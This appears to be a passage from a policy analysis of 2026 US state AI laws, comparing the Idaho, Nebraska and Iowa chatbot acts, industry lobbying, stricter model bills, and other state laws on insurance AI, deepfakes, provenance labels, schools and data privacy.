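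| Minor | A person under 18, if the operator has actual knowledge or reasonable certainty of that | Same as Idaho | Same in substance |
| AI notice for minors with accounts | A constant visible disclaimer, or a notice at the start of each session and at least every three hours | Same as Idaho | Same in substance |
| AI notice for all users | Required if reasonable people would be misled; no set interval | Same as Idaho | Required if a reasonable person would believe the chatbot is human; either constant or after every three hours |
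| Points or rewards at unpredictable intervals, meant to increase use | Banned for minors with accounts | Same as Idaho | Banned for all minor users |
| Sexual content | For minors with accounts, reasonable measures against explicit images, statements urging sexual conduct, and sexual objectification | Same as Idaho | Same in substance |
| Simulated humanity, romance or emotional dependence | Reasonable measures to prevent it for minors with accounts | Same as Idaho | Reasonable measures to prevent it, with no express limit to minors |
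| Privacy and account tools | For account holders, parents of children under 13 and, where the risks justify it, parents of teenagers | For minors with accounts and for parents on the same terms as Idaho | Same in substance as Nebraska |
| Suicide protocol | Must cover prompts about suicidal ideation | Must also cover self-harm | Must also cover self-harm |
| Claims to give mental health care | No deliberate, explicit claim to provide professional care | Same as Idaho | No deliberate claim that would make a reasonable person believe the service provides care requiring a license |
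| Enforcement | Attorney general only; injunction, plus penalties or actual damages, whichever is greater | Attorney general only; injunction, penalties, actual damages and costs | Attorney general only, who must also write rules; injunction, plus penalties or actual damages, whichever is greater |

Iowa's definition of an operator could leave some chatbots without one. If one company builds a chatbot and sells it to a second, which offers it to the public under its own name, the second company is the operator in Idaho and Nebraska. In Iowa, the second company could argue that it is not the operator because it did not develop the service, and the first could argue that it is not the operator because it did not make the service available to the public. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), an analysis for an association of privacy professionals, describes all the new state laws as regulating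 whoever deploys the chatbot to the public, which is correct for Idaho and Nebraska but less certain for Iowa.

Iowa's attorney general may clear up some of these doubts, because SF 2417 requires the office to adopt rules for administering the law. The act took effect on July 1, 2026, a year before it applies to anyone, according to LegiList's *SF 2417* (2026), so the office has time to write them. It could explain, for instance, what counts as a "reasonable measure" against sexual content. Idaho and Nebraska don't require such rules, and operators there may have to wait for a lawsuit to find out. Rules can't change a statutory definition, though, so the words "develops and" would remain a problem.

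Iowa's law is also the only one of the three with a periodic notice for adults. This rule is more specific than the Idaho and Nebraska duty but may protect adults less. An Iowa operator that chooses the periodic notice over the constant one must show it only "after every three hours of continuous interaction", so an adult who talks to a convincingly human chatbot for two hours might never see it. In Idaho and Nebraska, the operator must disclose "clearly and conspicuously" whenever reasonable people would be misled. All three laws avoid this problem for minors with accounts by also requiring a notice at the start.

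Iowa's law may restrict romantic chatbots more broadly than Idaho's or Nebraska's. Idaho and Nebraska require operators to restrain humanlike statements only in conversations with minor account holders. Iowa's clause refers to any "reasonable individual" and covers statements that "simulate a romantic interaction". Read literally, it would affect a company that sells an AI girlfriend to adults. The section's heading and two of the clause's four examples mention minors, which suggests a narrower reading, but the Iowa Legislative Services Agency's summary does not limit the duty to minors.

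All three versions of that clause are also ambiguous in another way. They require measures against statements that would lead a reasonable person to believe the chatbot is human, "including" claims of sentience, simulated emotional dependence, romantic or sexual innuendo and role-played adult-minor romances. An operator could argue that a user who sees a constant "this is AI" banner cannot be misled, so romantic talk beneath the banner is lawful. The wording doesn't settle the point, but the better reading is that legislators listed these statements because they wanted them stopped whether or not they mislead anyone. Otherwise the clause would add little to the disclosure duty.

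The clause on emotional dependence covers only statements that simulate dependence, and Iowa's version specifies dependence "on a minor account holder". The drafters had in mind a chatbot that tells a child it would be lonely without her. The clause does not address a child who comes to rely on a chatbot that never makes such a statement. The rule on sexual content covers explicit images, but it covers explicit written stories only if the text urges the minor to have sex, objectifies the minor or amounts to innuendo.

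### Penalties for 300 violations and for 2,000

In each state the basic penalty is $1,000 per violation, up to $500,000 per operator, so violations after the first 500 add nothing to the penalty. An operator with 2,000 violations would owe $500,000 rather than $2 million.

Idaho and Iowa make the operator liable for the penalty or actual damages, whichever is greater. Nebraska instead lists penalties, damages and the state's legal expenses as separate forms of relief, so the attorney general can ask for all three. Nebraska's penalty is "at least" $1,000 per violation, so a court can go higher as long as the total stays under the ceiling. The following figures assume either no proven damages or damages of $800,000, and leave out Nebraska's legal expenses.

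| Case | Idaho and Iowa | Nebraska |
|---|---|---|
| 300 violations, no proven damages | $300,000 | $300,000 to $500,000 |
| 2,000 violations, no proven damages | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 300 violations, $800,000 in damages | $800,000 | $1.1 million to $1.3 million |
| 2,000 violations, $800,000 in damages | $800,000 | $1.3 million |

None of the laws defines a violation. If an operator omits the three-hour reminder, the attorney general might count one violation for the faulty design, one for each child or one for each missed reminder. Depending on the count, a small operator could face a penalty of $1,000 or $500,000. The laws also do not specify whether the $500,000 maximum applies to each lawsuit or to all of an operator's violations combined. For the largest AI companies, that maximum is trivial, and an injunction or a large damages claim would matter more.

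Only Nebraska expressly allows its attorney general to sue on behalf of a person harmed by a violation. In Idaho and Iowa, a family's losses can increase what an operator owes, but neither statute provides for the family to receive the money.

### A 15-year-old using a chatbot in a social media app

Suppose a social media company adds a companion chatbot to its app and lets people try it without signing up. A 15-year-old talks to it every evening.

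In Idaho and Nebraska, the company would probably have no duties to this teenager under the new laws. Both laws exclude a feature within another application "that is not a conversational AI service". These words most naturally describe the surrounding application. A social media app mainly shows posts and videos, so on this reading it is not a conversational AI service, and the exclusion covers the chatbot inside it. A lawyer for the state could argue that the words describe the chatbot itself, but then the exclusion would remove only features that the law did not cover anyway.

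Iowa excludes a feature within another program "that does not have the primary purpose of simulating human conversation". Here too, it is grammatically unclear whether the test applies to the chatbot or the app, and if it applies to the app, the company is also exempt in Iowa. But Iowa's wording makes more sense applied to the chatbot than Idaho's and Nebraska's does. On that reading, Iowa excludes a small chat function that helps people search the app but covers a companion whose whole purpose is conversation. Iowa's exclusion is narrower than the Idaho and Nebraska version only if a court or the attorney general reads it this way.

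The teenager's lack of an account would matter even if the company offered the chatbot on a separate website, where the exclusion would not protect the company. In Idaho and Nebraska, companies owe their special duties toward minors only to account holders. Without an account, the teenager would get only the protections an adult gets. The company would have to show a notice if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, refer the user to crisis services after a prompt about suicide, and avoid deliberately claiming that the chatbot provides professional mental health care. The rules on sexual content and romance would not apply, even if the user had typed "I'm 15".

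In Iowa, two further protections would still apply. The ban on unpredictable rewards covers any "minor user" if the company knew or was reasonably certain of the user's age. The clause on humanlike and romantic statements, at least on its broader reading, also does not require an account. But Iowa's rules on sexual content and parental tools, like those elsewhere, would not apply.

If the teenager opened an account on the website and gave a true birth date, all of the duties would apply in all three states. An account on the social media app might not trigger all of them in Idaho or Nebraska, which define an account holder as someone with an account "to use a conversational AI service". A teenager who gave a false birth date would count as an adult until the company became reasonably certain that the teenager was a minor.

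### The common text and Google's part in it

The three laws share whole sentences, including the three-hour interval, the phrase "points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals" and the list of forbidden humanlike statements. Their drafts were even closer. As introduced, the Idaho Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1297* (2026) and Nebraska's LB 1185 both defined an operator as a person who "develops and makes available" a service. The Idaho Legislature's *Senate Amendment to S.B. No. 1297* (2026) and the Nebraska Legislature's *Amendments to LB1185* then deleted "develops and" and added an exclusion for customer service chatbots. Iowa kept "develops and makes available". These similarities are hard to explain without a common source.

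Transformer, a publication about AI policy, found the same structure in bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona and Georgia, and traced it to an Oregon law passed in early March. The newer bills added limits on companies' liability. Legislators in Idaho, Nebraska and Iowa had introduced their bills before Oregon passed its law, so that law cannot have been the only model. All of them may have drawn on the same draft.

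Google representatives spoke in person in support of the Idaho and Nebraska bills. In Idaho, Elizabeth Criner was the only witness before the Senate committee, according to the Idaho Legislature's *Minutes Senate State Affairs Committee* (2026). A month later, she was also the only witness on the bill before the House committee. In Nebraska, Google lobbyist Tim Hruza read from a company letter praising legislation that protected children "in the online world, not keeping them from it". The Idaho minutes record Criner making almost the same point.

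Hruza told the Nebraska committee that the bill would set a "consistent responsibility floor across the industry". He mentioned Google's Gemini apps, which already referred users to suicide hotlines. A company with such safeguards has a reason to want competitors to bear the same costs. Google also stood to gain from the exclusions for search engines, voice assistants and chatbots inside other products, since it offers all three, but the law would still cover its stand-alone Gemini app.

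It is less certain who wrote the bills. The hearing transcript, Nebraska Legislature's *Banking, Commerce and Insurance Committee* (2026), shows that Nebraska senator Brad von Gillern asked Bostar whether TechNet, an industry association, had brought him the bill. Bostar said it began with his own interest in the subject and that he then worked with industry on "the right kinds of statutory solutions". Google and the sponsors did not answer Transformer's questions about the company's part in drafting. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, told Transformer that lobbyists supply "full bill text and amendments" and use other groups to create the appearance of local support. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that counts Google and OpenAI among its members, said he had seen no model bill but that Google had been "consistent on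 what they want to see". Google plainly helped shape and promote these bills, but there is no public proof that it drafted them, and no comparable evidence ties it to Iowa's.

Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1185* (2026) lists no opponents. No one testified aloud against the bill, but the chairman reported one letter opposing it, twelve supporting it and one neutral. The statement lists Sean Owings, a private citizen, as a supporter, but he told the committee that he was neutral and called the bills before it "fiscally reckless clones". The bill also had noncommercial support from Mary Pipher, a clinical psychologist, who said that children who use chatbots as therapists may believe they are getting help when they are not.

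The hearing record is better evidence of what industry would accept than of what the public wanted. Even the Greater Omaha Chamber, which supported the bill, told senators that the penalties gave some members "slight pause". The committee then moved the bill a little further in industry's direction by adding the customer service exclusion, which Emily Allen of Tech Nebraska had suggested. It also changed "shall" to "may" in the provision on enforcement by the attorney general.

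### Exclusions, age and private lawsuits

Critics of the shared text mostly want stronger protection for children. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, who was following Hawaii's bill, told Transformer that such laws would let legislators feel they had fixed the problem while "the protections are still not there for minors". Public Citizen, a consumer group that promotes its own model bill, rates all three enacted laws as protecting minors only from "extreme harms". Its tracker, *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, lists an Iowa bill and a Nebraska bill that would have gone further by restricting manipulative features, but both failed in 2026.

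Eichen and Leong place Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Colorado among the states with the broadest definition of a regulated chatbot, because their laws are not limited to companion chatbots, which are built to sustain a relationship with the user. But a broad definition does little for a child whose chatbot falls under an exclusion. Transformer noted that the exclusion for chatbots within other services could exempt popular products from Meta and Google. Some exclusions make sense, such as one for a shop's returns assistant, which doesn't need parental controls or a protocol for suicidal children. Idaho's exclusion for video games is carefully written. It applies only if the game's chatbot stays on the subject of the game and does not discuss mental health, self-harm or material harmful to minors. The exclusion for chatbots within other services has no such condition, and there is no good reason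 for the difference, since a companion chatbot carries the same risks inside a social media app as outside one.

The definition of a minor has drawn criticism from opposing sides. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, which advocates AI regulation, told Transformer that the knowledge and account requirements were a "technical loophole". A company that suspects a user is a child, but has not been told so, can treat the user as an adult. *Iowa's new AI law is a start, but stronger regulations are needed* (Ritland, 2026) makes a similar complaint about SF 2417, which requires no age checks. Miller objected from the other side that Idaho's bill regulates companies according to users' ages without specifying how they should determine those ages. Members of the Idaho House committee also asked how operators would identify minors.

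Bagchi replied that there is "no way to verify a user is a minor without being privacy invasive". He feared that even Hawaii's standard of actual knowledge or reasonable certainty might push companies to check ages or collect more data about behavior. Checking everyone's age would intrude on adults' privacy too, because they would also have to identify themselves, but that is a weak reason to ignore what a user has already typed. A law could require operators to act on a stated age or school grade without collecting any new data. The three statutes may already require this with the words "reasonable certainty", but they give no examples, and a company could respond that none of its employees had read the conversation.

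Only the attorney general can enforce each of the three laws. None creates a private right of action, so an injured person can't sue under them. Jaisimha warned that an attorney general's office may lack the staff for such cases and often has to ask legislators for money. In Nebraska, Allen made the business case against private suits, saying they would bring "costly and unpredictable litigation" and drive startups and investors away. That worry has some basis when a law awards a fixed sum to anyone affected by a technical breach, because lawyers can then seek that sum for thousands of users. It applies much less to a suit by parents whose child was seriously hurt. The legislatures could have allowed suits for actual injury without allowing fixed damages, but none of the three did.

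Families may still have claims under older law, such as negligence or product liability, because none of the statutes expressly abolishes them. But Idaho's bars anyone from construing the act "to support a private right of action under any other law", so a family suing for negligence there probably could not rely on a violation of the act as proof.

Ritland, who helped draft Iowa's 2024 legislation on sexual deepfakes, also noted that SF 2417 does not require companies to report serious incidents, submit to independent audits, set minors' accounts to maximum privacy, or stop selling the health information that users confide to a chatbot. The Idaho and Nebraska laws omit the same requirements. Without incident reports, an attorney general will depend largely on complaints and news stories to learn of violations, which makes the lack of private suits a more serious problem.

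### The stricter model bills

In January 2026, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay released an alternative chatbot bill with the support of more than 70 organizations. In its announcement, EPIC contrasted the bill with the "weak and unproductive chatbot proposals" then circulating. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) sets out the June version, which covers all chatbots and users of any age. Chatbot providers would have to give notice before the first reply, every hour, and whenever someone asks whether the chatbot is a real person.

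The EPIC bill treats a user as a minor if the provider "knows or should know" from objective circumstances that the user is one. For those users, the provider would have to switch off any design feature that creates an unreasonable risk of death, a suicide attempt, a psychiatric emergency, compulsive use or emotional dependence. Unlike the state laws, the bill defines dependence by the user's condition, which is relying on the chatbot as a primary source of emotional support. It would also bar providers from using conversations for advertising and from training models on minors' conversations. Users could sue for $5,000 for each breach of the privacy rules and $5,000 in total for breaches of the notice rules.

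The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, would intervene earlier. Its *Safe AI for Kids Act* (2026) would bar a company from releasing a chatbot that minors are likely to use until an independent evaluator had certified it. The state, not the company, would assign the evaluator and pay it from a fund. Tests would include long conversations with simulated children. The company would need a new evaluation every year and after any substantive change to the model or its safeguards. AI companies change their models often, so this could mean almost continuous evaluation.

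The institute's bill has the most practical answer to the dispute over age. It requires actual knowledge that a user is a minor, but it is stricter than the state laws because it lists what establishes that knowledge. A user who states a minor's age or birthday, a school grade, or attendance at a high school legally counts as a minor. The 15-year-old without an account would qualify after typing one such sentence, and the company would not have to check anyone's identity.

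| Provision | Idaho, Nebraska and Iowa | EPIC and partners | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated AI notice | Every three hours for minors with accounts, unless a disclaimer is always visible | Every hour, for all users | Every hour, for all users, who must respond before continuing |
| Testing | None | Company assesses risks and publishes results every quarter | Independent certification before release |
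| Private lawsuits | No | Yes, for privacy and notice violations | Yes, for any violation that causes harm |
| Liability for injury despite reasonable care | Not in these laws | Yes | Yes |
| Money per violation | $1,000 penalty in the basic case, up to $500,000 per operator | $5,000 to a user for each privacy violation | Penalty of at least $7,500, more if the violation is deliberate or harms a minor |

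The Future of Life Institute would count each affected minor as a separate violation when a company's design is at fault. A careless design that affected 2,000 minors would cost the company at least $15 million in penalties, compared with a maximum of $500,000 in Idaho, Nebraska or Iowa. Private damages would be additional.

Both model bills would also make companies pay for injuries that their chatbots cause, even if the companies had taken all reasonable care. The institute's version applies even if no safer reasonable design existed. A rule like that gives companies a strong reason to keep minors off their chatbots altogether, which may be more than its supporters want. EPIC's version also covers ordinary customer service bots, because its definition of a chatbot has no exclusions. Chambers of commerce understandably preferred LB 1185. But the three legislatures also enacted none of the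 drafts' separable provisions that would have cost companies much less, such as the institute's list of statements that reveal a user's age or the ban on selling conversations.

*Safeguarding Children from AI Companion Chatbots*, from the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank, also proposed stricter rules, with model legislation that would bar children from companion chatbots. Legislators introduced versions of the EPIC bill in seven states during 2026, and Fairplay's *People First Chatbot Act Introduced in US House* announced a federal version.

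## Other AI laws passed in Republican-led states during 2026

Besides Idaho, Nebraska and Iowa, at least nine Republican-led states enacted AI laws in 2026: Alabama, Georgia, Indiana, Louisiana, Mississippi, Oklahoma, Tennessee, Utah and Wyoming. Most of these laws deal with a single use of AI, such as reviewing insurance claims or creating fake nude photographs.

The fullest lists are the law firm Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker* and WashU Law's *All AI Regulations by Jurisdiction*, but Orrick puts a Tennessee law under Texas, and WashU Law dates a Utah law almost eight months too early. Neither shows a 2026 law in South Carolina, where the Senate had unanimously passed a bill on AI in psychotherapy by May, according to LexBlog. New Hampshire's chatbot law took effect on January 1, 2026, so legislators must have passed it in an earlier session. Kentucky is not a Republican-led state because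 it has a Democratic governor.

### Chatbots and minors

Georgia's SB 540 is the strictest of the four chatbot laws that Republican-led states enacted in 2026. All nine sponsors were Republicans, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). On April 2, CCIA, the trade association that had opposed Nebraska's frontier model bill, asked Governor Brian Kemp to veto the bill in its *Veto Request Letter on GA SB 540* (2026). Kemp signed it anyway, the Georgia Senate Press Office announced on May 15 in *Majority Leader Jason Anavitarte Applauds Signing of SB 540* (2026). The law takes effect on July 1, 2027.

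As enacted, Georgia's *Senate Bill 540* covers fewer products than the Idaho, Nebraska and Iowa laws. It applies to chatbots designed to simulate a lasting human relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. The statute joins these features with "and", so a company could argue that a chatbot is exempt if it never raises the user's feelings first. Google's Gemini app, which the Idaho and Nebraska laws cover, might be exempt from Georgia's for that reason.

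Georgia's law requires much more for the products it covers. Operators must show every user a notice at the start of a session and at least every three hours, and must show minors one every hour. They must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from simulating a romance with a minor, urging the minor to keep secrets from parents, or feigning loneliness or guilt when the minor tries to leave. They must also restrain techniques that bring a child back, such as excessive praise, reminders to return for companionship, and requests for purchases to keep the relationship going. Like the Idaho, Nebraska and Iowa laws, Georgia's restricts chatbots that pretend to depend on a child, but it also restricts those that encourage a child to rely on them exclusively for emotional support.

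The 15-year-old who uses a companion chatbot inside a social media app, without an account, would be much better protected in Georgia. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) points out that Georgia's law has no general exclusion for chatbots inside other products, although the law exempts some chatbots in games, films and theme parks. Most of its duties toward minors apply when the operator "knows or reasonably should have known" the user's age, and a company would struggle to claim ignorance after the user typed "I'm 15". Only the privacy and screen-time tools depend on an account.

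Georgia requires age checks only before a user enters a mode that may produce sexually explicit content. The operator may estimate the user's age, rely on account information or, where necessary, verify identity.

The attorney general can seek up to $10,000 for each knowing violation, and each day counts as a separate violation for each affected user. A company that knowingly withheld the hourly notice from 2,000 minors on a single day could owe up to $20 million, 40 times the maximum penalty in Idaho, Nebraska or Iowa. An operator that broke the law unknowingly would owe no civil penalty but could still face an injunction, compensatory damages and the state's legal costs. For some first violations, the attorney general may instead allow 30 days to fix the problem.

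Georgia's law, like the other three, creates no private right of action. But it preserves "any other remedy available at law or equity", and unlike Idaho's chatbot act, it does not bar people from using it to support a private suit under other law. A family suing for negligence would have a better chance of citing a violation as evidence in Georgia than in Idaho.

The bill probably began with the same draft as the other three. LegiScan still lists its subject as "conversational AI services", and the final text protects developers of a "conversational AI service", a term it never defines. Georgia's legislators evidently replaced most of that draft but kept the protection for developers. In May, Georgia's law required more than any other state's companion law, according to the National Law Review's *Georgia Joins Other States in Regulating AI Companions* (2026), but it no longer does. Connecticut's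 law forbids offering minors a companion chatbot if its operator could reasonably foresee that it is capable of certain harmful interactions, and its list of those interactions is longer than any other state's, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026). California has since added independent child safety audits.

The original version of Tennessee's Curbing Harmful AI Technology (CHAT) Act, SB 1700, might have been stricter still. According to LegiList's *SB 1700* (2026), it would have barred operators from offering minors any companion chatbot capable of encouraging self-harm, violence, drug use or disordered eating. The Senate passed the bill 31 to 0 on April 14, and the House passed it 90 to 0 a week later. AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026) then described it as setting comprehensive chatbot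 requirements.

The bill became law, but an amendment had reduced it to an order for a study. The State of Tennessee's *2026 Tracked & Passed Legislation* (2026) lists it as Public Chapter 1082, effective May 22, and gives its subject as a study of potential regulation. A state advisory commission will carry out the study, according to BillTrack50's *TN SB1700* (2026). The bill's two lead sponsors were Democrats, and its enactment in this form is no evidence that Tennessee's Republicans would have accepted the original ban.

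### Health care and insurance

Tennessee enacted SB 1580, under which anyone who develops or deploys an AI system "shall not advertise or represent to the public" that the system can act as a qualified mental health professional (LexBlog, 2026). The Senate passed it 32 to 0 in February and the House 94 to 0 in March, according to AI Law Wiki's *AI & Law News for April 1, 2026* (2026). Governor Bill Lee signed it on April 1, and it took effect on July 1. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $5,000, and individuals can sue for damages or an injunction.

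The law regulates marketing, so a company may still sell a chatbot that discusses a user's depression every night, as long as it does not present the chatbot as a professional. The law is less clear about a chatbot that tells a user it is a licensed therapist when the company never advertised it as one. The user could argue that this is a representation by the company, and the company could reply that a private conversation is not a statement "to the public". Senator Page Walley, the sponsor, explained in committee that professionals may keep using AI as a tool.

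The health insurance laws respond to a different worry, that software will refuse care without anyone reading the patient's file. Insurers often require prior authorization, meaning their approval before a treatment. They may also "downcode" a claim, replacing the doctor's billing code with one that pays less.

Four Republican-led states set different rules for health insurers' use of AI. Iowa lets AI make the first review of a prior authorization request but forbids using it as the "sole basis" for denying, delaying or downgrading one. That wording leaves open how much a human has to do, so a reviewer who approved hundreds of automated denials after a glance at each might comply. Indiana requires a human to review the medical record when an insurer downcodes a claim for lack of medical necessity, and insurers must disclose when AI contributed to a refusal. Georgia lets AI take part in a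 decision, but a person must conduct a review, with a clinical peer participating, before a patient can receive a refusal. Utah only requires insurers to disclose their use of AI to the public, the state's insurance regulator, doctors in their networks and the people they cover.

Even Georgia's rule is weaker than a 2025 Texas law that bars reviewers from using an automated system to "wholly or partly" make a refusal. AI Law Wiki reports that Alabama also enacted a law on AI in health insurance, SB 63, in April. A Louisiana law requires doctors to tell patients aloud when they record a visit for AI to transcribe.

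### Deepfakes and content labels

Utah's HB 276, the most technical of these laws, has two parts, covering fake intimate images and provenance data, which records where a piece of digital content came from. The legislature passed it on March 5, 2026, and Governor Spencer Cox signed it on March 24, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Obligations for capture device manufacturer requirements enters into force*. Its Senate sponsor was Majority Leader Kirk Cullimore, who had received the White House memo against Utah's frontier model bill a few weeks earlier. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the enrolled text, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Modifications* (2026).

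When someone in Utah creates a picture with an AI image generator that has more than a million monthly users, the company behind the generator must put a "latent disclosure" in the file, which people can't see but software can read. The disclosure must give the date and time of creation, and it must also contain a digital signature that can prove whether AI created or substantially altered the picture, or a link to that information.

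When an AI generator makes a picture, it typically writes a short record stating that AI made the picture and when. Software runs the picture and the record through a formula that produces a short code, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters even one pixel. The company signs the hash with a secret digital key and stores the signature and the record in the file's metadata, the descriptive data attached to the picture. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature and recalculate the hash. If the hashes match, the record is genuine and nobody has changed the picture since the company signed it.

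Once the user posts the flood picture, a second set of duties applies to social media platforms, mass messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users. They must detect provenance data that follows widely adopted standards, let users inspect it, and not knowingly remove it where keeping it is technically feasible. Camera and phone manufacturers must add similar data to photographs and recordings made on devices they produce for sale in Utah from 2028, although they may let the owner switch it off.

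The system is easy to evade. A screenshot creates a new file without the original metadata, and the law doesn't forbid users to take one. A watermark embedded in the pixels can survive a screenshot, but the law only permits that method and doesn't require it. The law also doesn't require smaller generators to label anything, or any generator to label text. Missing data therefore doesn't show that a picture is real. The law is more useful to people who want to prove that their own pictures are authentic, such as news photographers, than to people trying to catch a careful forger.

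The section on AI generators also contains an apparent drafting error. It lets the company give "the name of the capture device manufacturer" in place of a digital signature, but an AI-generated picture has no capture device. The same phrase is in the section on cameras, where it makes sense. The state's Division of Consumer Protection enforces the provenance rules and can fine companies up to $2,500 per violation.

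Utah took much of this design from California's AI Transparency Act, which puts nearly identical duties on platforms and has a maximum penalty of $5,000. Utah's leaders were evidently more willing to follow California on labels than on catastrophic risk.

The other half of HB 276 lets people sue over fake intimate images. Before an online service generates such an image of a recognizable person, it must get that person's consent and check their identity. It must also keep a record for seven years. Delivering the image to the user who asked for it counts as distribution, so the victim can sue before it spreads. Victims can recover damages and legal fees, plus punitive damages for willful, reckless or malicious violations. Platforms that host the image must remove it within 48 hours of a valid notice, as the federal Take It Down Act of 2025 already requires.

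Companies received substantial protection in return. A generator is not liable if it has a published policy and reasonable safeguards, follows them and acts promptly on complaints. One that blocks all intimate images doesn't need a consent system. Victims must state specific facts in their first court filing to show that the company does not qualify for this protection. When suing a generator, it is enough to allege in detail that the service never asked for consent. Victims who fail twice to meet the filing requirement must pay the company's legal fees for the second round.

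Several other laws extend older offenses to AI. AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that Tennessee gave victims of sexual deepfakes a right to sue, and Idaho revised its 2024 law on explicit synthetic media. Louisiana made it a crime to possess AI-generated nude images of people under 17, or to use children's pictures to train a model to produce sexual abuse material. The state also requires disclosure on election messages that use AI to depict candidates or officials. Under Utah's SB 256, people who publish defamatory AI content cannot cite the use of AI as a defense, but they owe only actual damages if they remove the content within ten days of notice.

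### Schools, government and personal data

Idaho's S 1227 requires the state education department to write a framework for generative AI in public schools. Each district and charter school must then adopt its own policy, and companies that sell software to schools must disclose whether it uses AI. The law has no penalty for a district that ignores it. Governor Brad Little signed the bill on March 26, less than a week before he signed the state's chatbot law. The sponsor, Senator Kevin Cook, a software engineer, said that legislators "didn't tie down the bill" so that the rules could change with the technology (Lincoln, 2026, *‘The genie’s out of the bottle’*).

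Utah's HB 273 also requires local AI policies but lets the state withhold some technology funding from districts without an adequate one. Oklahoma's SB 1734 sets more of the rules in the statute itself. Teachers must direct any use of AI, schools may not make it the primary basis for grades, promotion or discipline, and parents must receive a yearly list of the tools and the student data involved. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reported in June that nearly all attempts to regulate AI in Oklahoma had stalled, so this law was one of the few exceptions.

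Indiana's SB 256 requires companies that sell AI and certain other technology to the state or local governments to confirm that they are not based in, or controlled from, a "foreign adversary" such as China or Russia. Public universities must also complete a security review before admitting a foreign student to an AI program.

Alabama, Oklahoma and Louisiana enacted general privacy laws that let consumers opt out of profiling for automated decisions about credit, housing, insurance, employment or health care. The right covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, so a company can avoid it by giving a person a genuine part in the decision.

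Two other laws mostly define terms. Mississippi adopted a uniform definition of AI, and Tennessee excluded AI from its legal definition of a person. Missouri's SB 1012, which failed, would have made the same exclusion. WashU Law also lists Wyoming's HB 102, but gives only its number and effective date.

### What Republican-led states regulated and avoided

The table lists the main laws other than the Idaho, Nebraska and Iowa chatbot acts. "Existing" means the law relies on penalties already in force for the same kind of conduct.

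| Subject | Law | Who must do what | Penalty or enforcement | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | Georgia SB 540 | Operators: notices, limits on romance and manipulation of minors, crisis protocol | Up to $10,000 per knowing violation, per user and day | July 1, 2027 |
| Chatbots | Tennessee SB 1700 | State commission: study possible regulation | None | May 22, 2026 |
| Mental health | Tennessee SB 1580 | Developers and deployers: no advertising AI as a mental health professional | Up to $5,000 per violation; private suits | July 1, 2026 |
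| Insurance | Indiana HB 1271 | Insurers: human review before downcoding; disclosure | Existing | July 1, 2026 |
| Insurance | Iowa HF 2635 | Review organizations: no refusal based on AI alone | Existing | July 1, 2026 |
| Insurance | Georgia SB 444 | Reviewers: a person and a clinical peer take part before any refusal | Existing | January 1, 2027 |
| Insurance | Utah SB 319 | Insurers: disclose use of AI | Existing | January 1, 2027 |
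| Health care | Louisiana HB 475 | Professionals: tell patients about recording for AI transcription | Licensing board | August 1, 2026 |
| Deepfakes | Utah HB 276, first half | Image generators and platforms: consent and removal | Private suits | January 1, 2027 |
| Content labels | Utah HB 276, second half | AI companies, platforms and device makers: origin data | Up to $2,500 per violation | January 1, 2027; devices from 2028 |
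| Sexual images of minors | Louisiana HB 119 | Everyone: no possession of AI-generated nude images of minors | Up to five years in prison, more for educators | August 1, 2026 |
| Elections | Louisiana HB 459 | Everyone: disclose AI depictions of candidates and officials | Up to $2,000 and two years in prison | August 1, 2026 |
| Schools | Idaho S 1227 | State and districts: framework and policies | None | July 1, 2026 |
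| Schools | Utah HB 273 | Districts: AI policy | Loss of some state funding | July 1, 2026 |
| Schools | Oklahoma SB 1734 | Districts: teacher control, limits on grading, notice to parents | None | July 1, 2026 |
| Government | Indiana SB 256 | Contractors: confirm no control by a foreign adversary | None | July 1, 2026 |
| Personal data | Alabama HB 351 | Companies: honor refusals of automated profiling | Up to $15,000 per violation | May 1, 2027 |
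| Personal data | Oklahoma SB 546 | Same as Alabama | Up to $7,500 per violation | January 1, 2027 |
| Personal data | Louisiana SB 386 | Same as Alabama | Up to $5,000 per violation | January 1, 2027 |

Few of these laws affect how a company builds an AI model. They mainly impose duties on insurers, schools, doctors and companies that offer particular products. No Republican-led state enacted a frontier model bill or a broad law against discrimination by algorithms. Colorado's Democrats also retreated from regulating such discrimination in 2026, when they greatly reduced their own law.

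Utah's SB 298 comes closest to an antidiscrimination rule. It bars issuers of programmable money (digital money with built-in rules on how people may spend it) from using AI to block payments because of a person's political opinions, religion, sex or ethnicity, and it lets customers sue.

*Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that states enacted 109 AI laws by July 1, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states enacting them fell by a larger share, from 39 to 29. About 61 percent of states under full Republican control (roughly 14 of 23) had passed at least one, compared with 69 percent of those under full Democratic control. States also enacted 28 data center laws, which Brennen counts separately. Oklahoma, for example, required utilities to recover the costs of serving data centers from the data centers themselves, and Idaho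 limited where data centers can get cooling water.

Brennen found no clear effect from the threat to broadband funding. On July 1, states with new AI laws had an average of $742.2 million in BEAD money, while those without had $920.9 million. But Brennen calculated that a single AI law in California would give the first group the higher average, and California has since enacted several. The comparison is also crude, because Trump's order threatens only the non-deployment funds, and a count of enacted laws leaves out the bills that Louisiana's legislators withdrew.

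The order may have influenced the subjects of the laws more than their number. It lists child safety and data centers among the topics Congress should leave to the states, and both were popular. Brennen concedes that they would have attracted attention without the order. Democratic-led states, which had less reason to please the White House, also took up chatbot legislation.

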